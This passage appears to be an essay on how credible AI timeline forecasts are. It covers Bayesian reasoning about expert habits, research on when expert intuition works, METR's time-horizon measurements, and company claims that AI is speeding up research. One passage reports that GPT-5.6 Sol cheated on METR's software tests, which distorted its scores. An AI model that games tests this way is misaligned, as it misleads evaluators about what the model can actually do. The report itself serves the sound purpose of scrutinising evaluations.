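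The three companies earned almost twice the revenue that the 421 forecasters of 2025 expected, even though those forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that many assumed would have produced only $19.2 billion. If paying for AI counts as adoption, customers adopted it faster than enthusiasts had predicted, so deployment doesn't always come later.

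Few forecasts of how much more people will produce with AI have been graded, and spending on AI tools doesn't measure this. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts of how AI will change the American economy, but most of them can't be checked for years. So far, the pattern of AI reaching benchmarks sooner than forecast but being deployed later fits cars, robots and weddings well, but fits revenue poorly.

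The pattern may also come partly from how people choose what to forecast. Cotra noted that she had picked her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are convenient both for forecasters and for companies that want to train models on thousands of similar problems. Wedding planning can't be practised and marked automatically on that scale, so forecasters have fewer scores to predict and models get less practice at it.

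## Do these habits make predictions less credible?

Somebody who thinks AI researchers argue badly may decide to ignore their dates. The usual argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The field's habits of argument would produce much the same predictions whether or not human-level AI were near.
2. The predictions rest on those habits.
3. No independent evidence supports the predictions.
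4. So the predictions deserve little weight.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it is modest. Critics who also claim that human-level AI must be a long way off need a further argument.

### What a habitual prediction is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, and then hears experts predict that it will. How much the reader should change that estimate depends on how likely the experts were to make this prediction even if it were false.

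If the machine has a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years, it will arrive in that time in 20 of 100 such situations. If experts say "within 20 years" 80% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false, they will be right 16 times and wrong 56 times. Hearing the prediction should then raise a reader's belief from 20% to only about 22%, because the prediction is correct in 16 of 72 cases. If the experts say it only 20% of the time when it is false, they will be right 16 times and wrong 16 times, and belief should rise to 50%.

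| Experts say "within 20 years" when true | When false | Belief after they say it | Belief if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 22% | 14% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |

In the first row, experts who break with the habit change the reader's estimate more than twice as much as experts who follow it. That doesn't make the habitual prediction false. It would count as evidence against human-level AI only if experts said "within 20 years" more often when that prediction was false than when it was true.

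Having more experts agree doesn't necessarily make a prediction more credible. Ten experts who each reached the first row's odds independently would raise the reader's belief from 20% to about 49%. If all ten picked up the same convention, the other nine add no evidence beyond what the first provides.

The same calculation applies to sceptics. Suppose a sceptic says "not within 20 years" 90% of the time when that is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A reader who thought machine intelligence had a 20% chance of arriving within 20 years should lower that estimate to only about 18%.

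Defenders of the field can fairly object that a prediction isn't false just because money or rivalry encouraged it. But such a prediction may be right only by chance, and we need independent evidence to know whether it is right at all. The motives matter when we are relying on the expert's word, but much less once the expert supplies data and a method we can check.

### Does the record fit the premises?

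The first premise is harder to accept because AI researchers don't always say "twenty years". In Michie's 1972 poll, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years. Replacing the example's 70% with 27% would raise the reader's belief to about 43%. This figure is rough, since it relies on one small poll. The 80% also remains an assumption, because nobody has a record of what experts say in the two decades before human-level AI arrives.

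Quotations in the press may fit the premise better, since near dates are likelier to get into print whatever most researchers think.

The recent surveys are also evidence against a fixed habit of predicting the same wait, because the wait researchers expected fell by more than half between 2016 and 2024. Excitement about ChatGPT could have caused some of that fall even if human-level AI were still a century away. But a chatbot that good is presumably more likely to appear when human-level AI is near, so the change in the surveys is some evidence that it is near, though it's hard to say how much.

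McDermott's advice to rename the UNDERSTAND loop G0034 suggests testing the second premise by removing the habit and seeing how much of the argument remains. Without the words "think", "learn" and "create", Simon's 1957 forecasts are supported only by a short list of programs, with no rate of progress. Russell and Norvig's chess forecast is unaffected, because it never depended on such words. *AI 2027* combines measured time horizons with an assumption about how their growth would speed up. The second premise is therefore true of some predictions but not others, and a critic has to check each one.

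That leaves the third premise. Independent evidence might come from the forecasters, if they had shown skill at this kind of problem, or from measurements that don't depend on opinion.

### When experts judge well

By the early 1990s, psychologists who studied decisions had repeatedly found experts biased, while those who studied thinking had found them far better than novices at nearly everything. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that the two groups disagreed because they had studied different tasks. The decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the other group at people who work on stable problems, such as physicists.

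Shanteau's review, cited in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and chess masters, but poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who wrote the article, had expected to disagree because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who had used it successfully. They agreed that intuitive expertise requires an environment with regularities and enough practice and feedback to learn them.

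Armstrong and Sotala turned Shanteau's conditions into a checklist and applied it to the date of human-level AI. Most of it looks much better for a forecast of next year's test scores:

| Experts do better when | Date of human-level AI | A test score one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| They get feedback | None until the machine exists | Within a year |
| The task repeats | It happens once | Many similar questions |
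| They can break the problem into parts | Partly, but nobody has an agreed list of parts | Usually |
| They agree about what they are judging | They use rival definitions | They share a published test |
| The problem is predictable | Unknown | Fairly, with sudden jumps |
| The thing they judge stays the same | No | No |
| They have decision aids, such as models | Few, and disputed | Trend lines and past results |
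| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |

Armstrong and Sotala thought that timelines clearly met only the last condition, but said forecasters could improve their position by splitting the problem up, building models and making interim predictions. That is good advice, but it works better for some parts of the problem than for others. Every year, forecasters can check their estimates of how fast computing power grows, but they can't do the same for estimates of how many new ideas the field still needs, even if they divide them into smaller guesses.

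Being an expert on AI doesn't by itself make someone's predictions credible either. Kahneman and Klein say that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for instance, can be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Stewart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that weather forecasters predicted temperature and rain very accurately, but Kahneman and Klein note that they do less well with hail. An AI researcher may likewise know which training method will work next month but have no special insight into what AI will be able to do in 2045.

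Kahneman and Klein are pessimistic about very long forecasts. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, who predicted distant events no better than newspaper readers did, and conclude that such predictions are impossible because history depends on accidents. AI might develop more regularly than politics, since thousands of engineers are working on it and the work would continue without any one of them. But nobody has shown that it is regular enough to make very long forecasts reliable.

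A forecast that meets the conditions can still be wrong, as the forecasters who badly underestimated the 2022 MATH scores found. The conditions mostly make errors visible early enough to correct. At the start of 2026, a METR researcher's median forecast was that the best time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 that year, while the earlier trend alone would have given a little under 20. A month later the researcher published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Somebody who said "2045" at the start of 2026 has since learned very little about whether that was a good guess.

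Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. AI forecasters face a milder version of this risk. If companies train their models for the tests that forecasters watch, scores will rise as predicted and forecasters will grow more confident, whether or not the models have improved at anything else.

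Forecasters can't use their own confidence to judge whether their predictions are right. Kahneman and Klein warn that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is thin and repetitive. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps eloquently, about the stars and still can't predict anything.

### Does a forecast have to meet the standards of science?

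*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay from an effective altruism forum, objects to three kinds of argument for short timelines. The first is the detailed story, such as *AI 2027*. These stories persuade because each event leads naturally to the next, but the essayist notes that one can always write another with a different ending. The second is the home-made model, which hides the writer's guesses. In the essayist's Finnish city, where rival politicians regularly present conflicting forecasts for the same railway, people say that "a skilled user of Excel can justify any decision". The third is "evidence mismatch", or using evidence for one thing as if it were evidence for another. For example, people cite fast progress on software tasks that a computer can grade as a reason to expect fast progress at everything.

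The essayist wants decisions about AI to rest on studies that other researchers have examined and, ideally, repeated. The predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon, and that it will cause the disaster some people expect, are extraordinary claims and so need extraordinary evidence.

In the comments, a reader who agreed that many forecasters overrate their methods asked what neutral test would decide what counts as "evidence". The reader pointed out that peer review hasn't prevented a crisis of results that nobody can reproduce, and that biologists learn from mice even though mice aren't people. The essayist replied that the real test of a study is the criticism it gets after publication. The reader also argued that doing nothing is a decision too, and has no better scientific support when the evidence is thin. The essayist answered that the same money could go to causes with proven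 benefits instead.

A post on Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, defends scientific norms better than the essay does, even though it raises concerns about their drawbacks. It compares science to a court. A judge makes the jury ignore rumours about where the defendant was, although rumours are often true, because people with biases and conflicting interests need rules they can all accept. Scientists exclude speculation for similar reasons, so science reaches the truth more slowly than some individuals do. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Scientists took about another eighty years to reach a consensus, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came 94 years after his estimate.

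AI may not allow that much time. A randomised trial by METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tested the tools of late 2025, the experiment no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their normal tasks without AI. Planned Obsolescence argues that science's conservative norms could be fatal in such a fast-moving field. But it also warns that if governments stopped insisting on scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well.

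Arrhenius is an attractive example partly because he was right. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but they didn't. I. J. Good warned of machines far beyond human intellect and expected them by about 1994. To know how far to trust speculative warnings in general, we would need to know how all those made in 1896, or 1968, turned out, not just the ones we remember with admiration.

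Arrhenius published a mechanism and a calculation that others could redo, and both have held up well, but he wrongly expected industry to need centuries to change the air noticeably. His case supports taking a speculative mechanism seriously long before there is a consensus, though it gives much less support to anyone's predictions of when the effects will arrive.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different decisions in mind. The essayist accepts inexpensive government preparation for hypothetical AI threats as part of general emergency planning, but objects to drastic measures. The reader proposed, among other things, requiring outside audits of companies that train the largest models. How much evidence a decision needs depends on the consequences of being wrong. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million. It is worth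 taking if the danger is more than 5% likely, so whether expert testimony has raised our belief to 22% or to 50% makes no difference. If the precaution costs $8 million, the threshold is 40%, so it is worth taking at 50% but not at 22%, and the decision depends on the quality of the testimony.

People can therefore act on a forecast that isn't established science, as long as it is open to the criticism the essayist values. Others must be able to see how the forecaster got the answer and change the assumptions.

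### METR's time horizons

The best candidate for independent evidence is the time horizon. To measure it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

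1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6. On a task a tenth as long, about 70 minutes, the formula gives an 80% chance of success.

The choice of success threshold therefore changes the reported time horizon by a factor of ten. Most employers would not keep someone who failed at half of all day-and-a-half assignments. At 99%, the same curve would give a horizon of about 20 seconds, but this mainly shows that the curve is unreliable that far out. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks. It reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

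METR meets several of the standards that most timeline predictions fail. It has published its method, its analysis code and its data, though only about 15% of the tasks, since models might otherwise train on them. It also corrects its errors publicly. Until 3 March 2026, its calculation included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat and overstated its most famous result, the 50% horizons of recent models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that removing the penalty lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

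The same document reports many other weaknesses. Altering the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes would lower its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The score would fall despite the better performance because the curve could then drop more steeply. Leaving out the public tasks also lowers the horizon, to just over 7 hours, mostly because of five machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

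METR's test suite mainly lacks long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and that METR had timed people on only five of those. Researchers estimated the rest, and METR found that such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three or four. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more, and METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable.

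Then models began to cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | |

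The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure seems right if we want to know what the model will reliably do when given a job. But it may understate what the model could do without cheating, and no scoring rule can determine that from attempts in which it cheated. METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

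Outsiders have used the published data to check the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10%. This is fairly reassuring for forecasters because, at four months per doubling, an error of that size moves the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about five months.

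The choice of starting year matters much more. METR's doubling time is about 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over seven doublings. Models would need about 4 years at the slowest rate, 2.6 at the middle one and 1.8 at the fastest.

Each doubling of an AI's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR put GPT-4 at under 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour in early 2025, so models passed through this easier range between those dates.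 If Fithian is right, METR's chart overstates progress in those two years and understates progress afterwards.

The larger gap is between these tasks and human-level AI. METR warns that its tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. It also warns that the human completion times it uses are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Naam sees a selection bias, because tests that a computer can mark leave out the messiest work.

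METR has started to fill the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially but models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced nothing METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

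So the third premise is too strong. Time horizons are evidence that doesn't come from anyone's habits of argument, and they could have shown no improvement. They are good evidence that AI is quickly getting better at software tasks with checkable answers, which makes it more likely that human-level AI is close. But they don't measure how close. A forecaster who uses METR's chart to predict a date for human-level AI has to make a further inference from long software tasks to nearly all intellectual work, and that is where the old habits can do the most harm.

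### When the company does the measuring

AI companies also publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research. If AI can do that research, progress could accelerate, so these figures are more directly relevant to timelines than any test score, but they are much harder to check.

Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up from AI vary widely with the method. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites speed-ups of at least 1.5 times and about 1.7 times from the company's technical reports on two recent models. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In informal staff polls, employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

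The people polled could still be roughly honest. If a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part 12 times faster, coding falls from 50% of the original week to about 4% of it. The other half takes as long as before, so the researcher is less than twice as fast overall. The company gains even less if the whole team has to wait for the same computers to finish an experiment.

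From August to October 2026, METR worked inside Anthropic with access to staff, training data and the results of unreleased models. Infobae reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very unsure of that figure. It also warned that its index covers work that is easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

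METR's report is stronger evidence than Anthropic's, for the reason given in the probability example. Anthropic might well have reported a large speed-up whether or not there was one, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and fast progress suited both purposes. People who report something they didn't expect are less likely to be repeating a convention, and METR's team, by Mowshowitz's account, had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

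METR isn't fully independent of the companies, though. When it evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the 2026 report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the key evidence for the conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and withholding them may even be good for safety.

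Anyone who doubts that Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour time horizon can download the data, drop the public tasks and get 7 hours, but outsiders still can't recalculate this report's factor of two. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation from that factor puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. But Anthropic blacked out the analysis of possible obstacles, and METR had changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and said it wasn't confident in its conclusion.
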